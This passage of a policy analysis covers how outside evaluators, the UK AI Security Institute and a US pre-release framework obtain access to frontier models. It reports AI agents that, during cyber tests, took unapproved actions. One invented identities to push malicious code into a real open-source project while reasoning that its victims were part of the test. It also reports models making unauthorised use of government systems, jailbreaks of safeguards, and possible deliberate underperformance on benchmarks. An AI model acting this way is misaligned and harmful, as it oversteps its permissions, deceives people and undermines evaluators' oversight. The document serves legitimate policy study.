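Researchers can avoid needing permission by testing models that anyone can download. In *Evaluation reports*, METR labels its 2025 tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba "no company involvement". Longpre and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models were popular with researchers for the same reason. However, the Llama 2 licence ended a user's right to the model if its outputs appeared in intellectual property litigation.

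Evaluators under contract can examine a system more deeply, as the monitoring flaw at Anthropic shows, but only the parts both sides agree to examine. Brundage and colleagues add that companies often update their systems without giving evaluators a chance to reassess the risks. Researchers using the public product can retest it after an update, and many more people can look for problems. Longpre and colleagues cite more than a dozen papers in which outsiders found weaknesses in released models.

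The choice of evaluators is the weakest part of the contract system. Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression from informal discussions that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its access programmes. They added that applicants without connections to a company might never hear back. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that people from poorer parts of the world are underrepresented among evaluators. A narrow group may overlook harms that mainly affect people outside it.

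Evaluators' political ties also cause disputes. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. Such ties don't show that a test is wrong, but critics have more reason to question the choice of evaluator when the company being evaluated can make it.

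### The companies' concerns

The companies accept outside testing in principle. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that such assessments can help confirm safety claims and bring in expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to each company.

AI companies worry most that embedded evaluators will take secrets to a competitor. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned laptops, checks on material leaving the building and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they supervised. With a strict enough rule, an evaluator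 might pose less risk than the company's own engineers, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

METR agrees that a company may reasonably check a report for secrets. Charnock and colleagues would allow narrow redactions but leave editorial control with the evaluator, who would tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. This seems a fair compromise, though it depends on the evaluator being willing to complain.

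Companies also worry that a promise not to punish researchers could protect people with bad intentions. Longpre and colleagues reply that someone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules would lose the protection. This condition addresses the legal worry better than the practical one, because a company can't take back dangerous information once a model has supplied it. Vetting researchers in advance makes more sense for tests involving weapons than for tests of political bias.

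Publishing results raises a similar problem. According to UK AISI, its Canadian counterpart recommends that evaluators explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold sensitive test questions and details that would help people get past a model's safeguards.

Reputational risk and legal liability are harder to deal with. An evaluator may discover that a company's public assurances are false, and a court may order the evaluator to hand over its records. Charnock and colleagues say that developers will largely have to accept these risks, since evaluations are meant to find problems. They also see voluntary schemes as unfair, because companies that invite evaluators in take on risks that companies can avoid by refusing. They mention that contracts could let a company withdraw before publication. This might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but it would also let the company withhold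 the most important findings.

The last concern is the time that engineers, lawyers and security staff have to spend supporting the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think standard contracts would help and that the benefits easily outweigh the burden. They expect the burden to be heavier for the evaluators, because few organisations can do this work and they may have to give up other tests to do it.

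### Standards, laws and money

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, see growing agreement on such conditions but little discussion of how to enforce them. Charnock and colleagues propose more demanding terms for embedded evaluators, who would be present continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and take serious unresolved problems to the company's board. A company that refused a request for information would have to give a specific reason.

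Governments have also started to write guidance for outside evaluators. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Neither this document nor AEF-1 requires a company to give anyone access.

Some American states are going further, as Kalkar and colleagues describe:

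- Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.
- Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems.
- California will officially designate qualified evaluators, but does not require any developer to use one.
- Virginia is studying whether such organisations would be useful.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department has licensed.

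Of the four, the Illinois law gives evaluators the most secure position, but it requires the developer to "retain" the auditor, which appears to let the company being audited choose who audits it. Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. A separate administrator would assign evaluators and pay them for completing each stage, whatever they concluded. All four researchers belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have an interest in the field's growth. However, their proposal addresses a conflict that METR describes from experience.

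Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum would pay into first. Evaluators would then depend less on any one company, but they would still depend on the industry as a whole unless someone outside it controlled the fund.

Kalkar and colleagues also recommend that evaluators be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding. A company could then no longer pass an evaluation by withholding information that might have made it fail.

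## Model access for the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government tester that doesn't need AI companies' money, but it does need access to their models, which British law gives it no power to demand. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill. Its access began with a promise in November 2023, and the White House interrupted it for a few weeks in autumn 2026.

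### The promise at Bletchley Park

The institute grew out of a meeting in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls them telling him that the pace of development surprised even them. He announced the institute in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. A few days earlier, his government said in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) that it had encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the summit.

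Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's best-known text, but no company did. The testing promise came from a smaller session on the second day between a group of governments and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to the British chair's statement on the session, the participants agreed that governments should help test new models for serious dangers before and after release.

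The promise is recorded only in the host's unsigned note of a meeting. The note leaves out nearly everything a tester would want in writing: how many days before release a model should arrive, whether the tester may switch off its safeguards, who may publish the results, and what happens if the tester finds a danger. The Seoul commitments six months later did not fill these gaps or require companies to give any government access to a model.

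### The first tests

In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let AISI test their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had given it anything close to early access. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that companies could not go through a separate procedure in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

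According to Computer Weekly, a committee of MPs took up reports that AISI had not received the access that companies had "voluntarily agreed" to at Bletchley. Clegg's objection is reasonable if dozens of countries want to run their own tests. It was weaker in early 2024 because very few governments could test a frontier model then, and Meta had attended the session where the companies made the promise.

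Access improved that summer. Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June. *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that both companies signed memorandums of understanding with AISI's American counterpart in August, covering access to new models before and after release.

The British and American institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. They examined both models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. They also tried to get round Claude's safeguards, and publicly known tricks worked in most cases. o1 solved 45% of a set of hacking challenges, while the best model the testers compared it with solved 35%.

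The institutes published a technical report on each model, 28 days after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's. Customers therefore started using both models before they could read the findings, although the companies could have acted on them sooner. The institutes cautioned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

### How the terms changed in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 AISI was getting more than the model itself. Between May and August of that year, it worked with OpenAI on the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, mainly to stop people using them to make biological weapons. CyberScoop lists what OpenAI said it had provided:

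- prototypes of safeguards that it had not made public
- versions of the models without any safeguards
- internal guidance on its safety policies
- access to the models it uses to monitor safety, and other custom-made tools.

This is deeper access than most of the private evaluators have described. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it would be hard to write a statute requiring its engineers to build tools and explain their defences, as OpenAI's did. The list comes from OpenAI, so it shows what the company provided but not any AISI requests it didn't meet.

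The government publishes little about which companies cooperate. In October 2025 the AI minister said in a parliamentary answer that the institute had tested more than 30 models since it opened, some before release and some after (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). The following January, another member asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had Google's Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models being tested (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). This policy may help keep companies willing to cooperate, but it also protects any company that does not. The public had learned about AISI's late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only because Google told journalists.

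The government argues that the tests make models safer. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* says that AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes" before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Outsiders can rarely check a particular fix, because the developer has usually made it before anyone else sees the model.

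AISI's results sometimes reach the public quickly. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company had held it back from general release. That month two ministers warned business leaders about the new danger in a letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). The law firm Wiggin quotes them as writing that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Early access let the government warn businesses before the model was widely available.

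In May, Microsoft said it had signed a testing agreement with AISI similar to one it had just made with the US testing centre CAISI (Insurance Journal, 2026). Narayan discussed the government's approach with MPs at a hearing on 8 July (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He told Parliament that AISI was receiving the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment (eWEEK, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026).

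### An accident during AISI's own tests

Tests at this depth carry risks. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 cyber tests on agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters for cyberattacks. According to eWEEK, the agents took 19 actions that AISI had not approved, across ten of the runs. Agents built on Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

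In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI stopped the tests and investigated. In October it published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

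The episode supports both sides of the argument about access. AISI found and published a serious fault that matters to anyone who lets such agents work unsupervised. But a company asked to hand over a model with its filters off has reason to ask how securely the tester will run it. Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September, in the statement *Artificial intelligence update*, that AISI was limiting internet access, monitoring its tests in real time and strengthening its isolated test environments.

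### The model that AISI did not receive

In the same week, newspapers reported that Anthropic had released its newest cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without giving it to AISI first. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, credits the story to the *Financial Times* and writes that the company had never bypassed the institute before. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out around the same time.

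Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others, including partners abroad. The announcement does not make clear whether Anthropic chose to exclude AISI or the government asked it to. Anthropic had reason to be careful either way, because the Trump administration had banned exports of the previous generation of the model over the summer. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and others, but did not say whether it had access to the model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that the institute did not.

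On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), an account of Politico's story, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official said the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

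An American and a British official each confirmed the request, so its existence is fairly well established. The accounts are much less clear about when the White House made it and how far the companies complied. Politico wrote that Anthropic "appears to have agreed", based on Mythos 5.1, but that model was released about three weeks before the report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, although the other accounts name only Mythos 5.1. Nobody reported a specific OpenAI model that AISI failed to receive.

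The official's description of a standing policy is also hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra in early September. American agencies may have already finished with Astra, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes (relayed by Butcher, 2026, in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Butcher calls the original instruction an order, while most other outlets call it a request. Reuters could not get immediate comment from the president's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026), so the public evidence for the reversal was thinner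 than the evidence for the request.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had released it by early September.

### What follows when access has no legal basis

Because the arrangement was voluntary, Anthropic could end AISI's access without breaking a rule, giving notice or stating a reason. AISI is not known to have had a contract or statute it could enforce. Britain regained access by lobbying, so it could lose access again if relations with Washington worsened.

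The White House was not a party to the arrangement between AISI and the companies, but it had far more influence over the companies than the British government did. They are American, they need American licences and contracts, and the administration had shown that summer that it would restrict exports of a model. Its requests are difficult to refuse even without legal force. In July, researchers had already warned MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A Commons committee published a similar warning the next day, saying the country might not be able to count "even on its allies".

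Short interruptions matter because outside evaluators sometimes have only about a week with a model before release, so a 17-day pause could cover the entire testing period. AISI could still test the model after release, but the company would then have to fix any fault in a product people were already using.

The American position is understandable. If a model can find flaws in government computer systems, the government of the country where it was built will want to repair its own systems before the model is shared abroad, even with an ally. That is a reason for the US to go first, but the two governments could test at the same time, as they did in 2024. British findings might also help the Americans with their repairs.

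### The arguments over a British access law

The first argument for a law is certainty. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's rules. They add that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. A law would also treat companies equally, whereas a voluntary scheme favours those that refuse to cooperate.

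Some want a law to do more than give testers access to models. In July 2026 a research group proposed a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for a model's release and step in when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*.

Narayan defended the voluntary system at a February 2026 hearing, recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, pointed out that Britain does not require prior approval for AI as it does for medicines. Narayan answered that AI is more like the internet than a medicine. He argued that existing laws on privacy, equality and online safety apply once people use a product, and that AISI adds an early look that few other countries have. He called this combination "an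 appropriate starting position". The government also holds that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use.

His argument works well for harms a regulator can correct afterwards, such as discrimination by a recruitment tool, but less well for cyberattacks carried out with a model, because the attacker may do the damage before a regulator opens a case. AISI concentrates on the second kind of harm. Giving it a right of access would also be a much smaller step than requiring approval for every model, since AISI could test models but not block their release.

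A more practical objection is that a British law might not apply to the companies. The MPs acknowledge that most of the leading models come from firms in the United States and China, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give companies that want British customers a reason to comply. But Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so a duty triggered by a British launch would not have covered it. If the US government banned an export outright, the company would have to choose which government to obey, and would probably choose its own.

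A law would have helped more against the September request, as the press described it. A company with a legal duty to AISI could have told the White House that it was not free to comply. It could also have asked the two governments to settle the matter, instead of quietly choosing which one to refuse.

Compulsion might also make companies less cooperative. A company required to hand over a model may provide only what the law specifies, without extras such as the prototypes and custom tools that OpenAI supplied in 2025. According to eWEEK, the law would also need to define whether a test covers only the model or also an agent with tools, passwords and access to a network. The July tests showed that these details determine what a tester can find.

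Britain could combine the two approaches by setting a legal minimum for access and leaving deeper access to voluntary arrangements. The minimum would have to cover models that a company uses or releases only abroad, and it would still depend on an understanding with the United States.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of AI evaluators, define the standards those firms must meet and research subjects such as tracing what AI agents have done. Institutes in several other countries already use Inspect, AISI's testing software. The proposed work would make AISI useful even if the companies denied it access, but it would not replace what AISI learned from Mythos in April.

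### Where legislation stands

Labour ministers have delivered less than they promised. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants AISI to become a regulator, says Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Labour would work to make the companies' commitments mandatory. It says the government also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. The Tony Blair Institute said ministers were drafting a bill on the public safety risks of frontier AI. No such law was in force in November 2026, when the MPs wrote that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

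| Proposal | What it would do | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government bill on frontier AI | Make some voluntary commitments binding | Promised earlier, not law |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Under planned amendments, make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches | Government bill; the *Telegraph* reported the amendments in October |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, and monitor and restrict possible precursors | Private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, due before Parliament on 8 September |
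| *Guardrails for growth* | Close ten gaps, including the lack of powers for model access | Committee recommendations, with no legal force |

The planned amendments to the cyber bill deal with what happens after a breach and place the duty on companies that run services such as power and transport, so they would not give AISI access to models. Sobel's bill, which ControlAI drafted, goes much further than requiring model access. It is a private member's bill, and such bills seldom become law without government support.

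Ministers have become more open to legislation over the year. In July, Narayan told MPs that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. On 23 September, the day before Politico's report, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

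On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, published a letter from AISI and quoted it to a committee of MPs. AISI wrote that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed how uncertain this was. According to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham then set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. Under independent verification, outside experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", would check how developers manage risks.

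Liam Byrne, one of the MPs at the hearing, asked whether the companies would accept this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's published work. Burnham replied that he had been speaking directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was necessary. He presented the principles as the start of a conversation that Britain would continue when it took over the G20 presidency.

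## The unpublished US framework for testing models before release

AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, also tests models by agreement with their developers. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memorandums of understanding, which usually record the parties' intentions without being legally enforceable. Microsoft signed an agreement in spring 2026. That autumn the centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI.

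In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a more formal system for testing AI models before release. They finished its rules within two months, showed them to selected companies and have refused to publish them.

### What the executive order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3, which deals with testing, sets a 60-day deadline for the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. They must consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but the order does not mention CAISI.

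Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers, CISA and other defence officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

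A test of hacking ability measures the danger more directly than a threshold of computing power, and would catch a small model that was very good at hacking. But a developer can't tell in advance whether its model will qualify under a secret test, whereas it can calculate computing power for itself. The test also covers only one kind of danger, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would escape review if it was mediocre at hacking.

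Under clause (b), officials design a voluntary framework through which developers can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

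The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) points out that, under the order, the 30 days would come before a limited release to trusted partners. Several accounts describe them instead as a review before public release. If a company planned to give its partners a model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and the public might not get it until November or later.

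The phrase "up to" also makes 30 days the maximum, so a company that handed over its model one day before the partners received it would still comply. The full period contains only about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most outside evaluations. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow their releases. A White House spokeswoman, quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, called the final order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security.

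The same clause makes government access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These requirements address the companies' fear that testers will leak their work, but they could also stop testers from warning anyone outside government about what they find. The order does not require a public report on a model.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. This guarantee is limited because section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, including export controls, which the administration used against Anthropic later that month.

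### The reviews that came before the framework

*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) says that the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market in June by imposing export controls. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before making them available. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, says that by about 1 July more than 100 American institutions had Mythos back, but the public was still waiting for Fable 5 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz called the arrangement an "ad hoc licensing regime".

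The government also worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6's general release on 9 July. On 21 July Google said it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it. All these reviews happened before the framework was ready, so they show how the administration treated new models that summer but not what the written rules require.

A company that has seen the government pull a competitor's product from the market has good reason to volunteer for a review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". The phrase fairly describes the Anthropic case, but it is less clearly true of every developer, since a company whose models are weak at hacking has little to fear from refusing a review.

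### What reporters have learned about the framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

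Most of what outsiders know about the rules comes from unnamed people who attended such meetings or heard about them. Nolan's article collects much of it.

| | The order's public text | Reported content of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose national security risks |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Officials from several parts of the administration |
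| Timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Up to 30 days, with the model as close to launch-ready as possible |
| Security | Protections against leaks, theft and insiders | A high-security environment, detailed access logs and limits on access by the company's own staff |
| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | Names unknown |

Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant, because a late round of training can change what a model can do, but it leaves less time to fix serious faults. If reviewers find one in the fourth week, the company has to delay the launch or release a model it knows is flawed.

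The limit on a company's own staff using a model before release would go well beyond the published order. Developers often use a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, and outsiders have had little say over this. Nolan notes that an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the summer's hacking incidents. However, her information about the limit comes from an Axios report, and it is unclear how strict the limit is or whether it applies to staff who are still testing the model.

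The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported this the day after the August meeting. The exemption is hard to defend on security grounds alone, because testing before release matters more for open models. A company can withdraw a closed model or add filters to it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The administration may have concluded that the leading Chinese developers of open models would not volunteer anyway, and that reviews would only slow down their American competitors.

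It is not publicly known which models have gone through the finished framework or which companies have formally joined it. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations in September looks like the trusted-partner stage in the order. The White House also reportedly asked that month to test new models before Britain did, which suggests that some reviews were under way. Neither proves that officials were following the framework they had finished in July.

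### The refusal to publish

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, the White House official replied that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" a document to everyone. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

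On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), brought together groups that seldom agree about regulation, from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and R Street on the right. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but they wanted the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, partly because Congress was considering its own rules for frontier models.

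Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that challenges what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. The act gives the public a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The nonprofit sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, 2026). In its motion, it argued that the executive branch had asserted "new, undisclosed authority" over frontier models.

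Two weeks later it narrowed the request to the text of the framework, the terms given to companies that join a government clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse. The order had created the clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

The government answered on 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post that links to the government's letter, officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, saying they could not reasonably separate any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

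The letter came with an index of the records, so the public now at least knows the framework's title, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", its date, 31 July, and its length, seven pages. The government cites three exemptions for it:

- Exemption 1, for properly classified national security information
- Exemption 3, for information that another statute keeps secret
- Exemption 5, for internal deliberations and legally privileged material.

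The first exemption, for classified information, seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified some of it, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The third, Exemption 5, is also open to challenge. Courts generally let agencies protect the discussion that leads to a policy but not the policy itself, and the administration had already shown this one to outside companies. Exemption 5 fits another record on the index much better, a draft of the executive order from 24 May that discusses legal authority.

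A judge can read the withheld pages in private and order the release of some or all of them. That review would be the first independent check on the government's claims, though the judge would decide only what the law allows the government to withhold, not whether the framework is good.

### Fewer public reports from the testing centre

CAISI could have given the public some information about the models under review, but it has stopped publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says that Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports on how safely AI systems performed had suddenly stopped. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

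The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* account cited in MeriTalk's *Trump administration taps Chris Fall to lead CAISI*. His replacement, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office, resigned a few months later. The head of the parent institute has run the centre since. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

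Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had cited a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

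Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. The Associated Press found no altered findings, but outsiders would have trouble spotting one without published reports. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash vehicles, analyse the results and publish the data.

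### What the administration asks of companies

The administration has kept its own rules private while asking companies to be more open. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, which he posted on social media the same day. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*) and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

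The White House took a harder line ten days after the signing. Anthropic had told the government that its models had made unauthorised use of government and other systems. One model had filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, and another incident involved a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The State Department processed none of the applications, and nobody had hacked its systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full response of the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders wrote that disclosing incidents "is not optional" and told AI companies to do so immediately.

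They did not cite a law that creates this duty, name a penalty or define an incident. State laws such as California's SB 53 are clearer on all three. Companies that want good relations with Washington will probably report incidents anyway, but one that did not could reasonably argue that it had broken no rule. The statement also called for "immediate and full transparency" to the affected organisations and the public, a higher standard than the administration has applied to its own framework.

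### How much of the secrecy is justified

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. A serious test of hacking ability may use unpublished software flaws or techniques that American agencies rely on, and publishing them would show other governments what those agencies know. Publishing the questions would also ruin the test, because developers could train their models on them, on purpose or by accident.

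Publishing the exact threshold carries a smaller risk. A developer might keep a model just below it, or make the model underperform on the test. But the order already lets officials share their assessments with developers, who have the most to gain from gaming them, so keeping the threshold from everybody else does not prevent this. Google publishes the level of hacking ability it considers critical, so it is possible to describe a threshold without revealing the test behind it.

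The danger in publishing the procedure is much harder to see. Readers would learn which officials take part, how a company applies, what happens when reviewers find a fault and how the government picks trusted partners. The government might need to redact a few details, such as where it stores the models. The 28 organisations asked for roughly this division. Without a judge's confirmation, it is difficult to accept the government's position that it can't release even part of a seven-page document.

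Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret* compares the framework to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. American regulators publish the rules for banks but keep examiners' findings about a particular bank confidential. The comparison supports a similar compromise for AI, in which the administration would publish the framework but keep each model's results private.

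Without the rules, nobody outside can check whether officials treat companies equally. Anthropic might well wonder whether they do, since it has been the target of export controls and a former employee lost the top job at the testing centre. The government may have had good reasons for each decision, but a company that suspects unfair treatment can't point to a published standard. The choice of trusted partners raises the same problem. A bank with early access to a model that finds software flaws can repair its systems before its competitors know what to look for.

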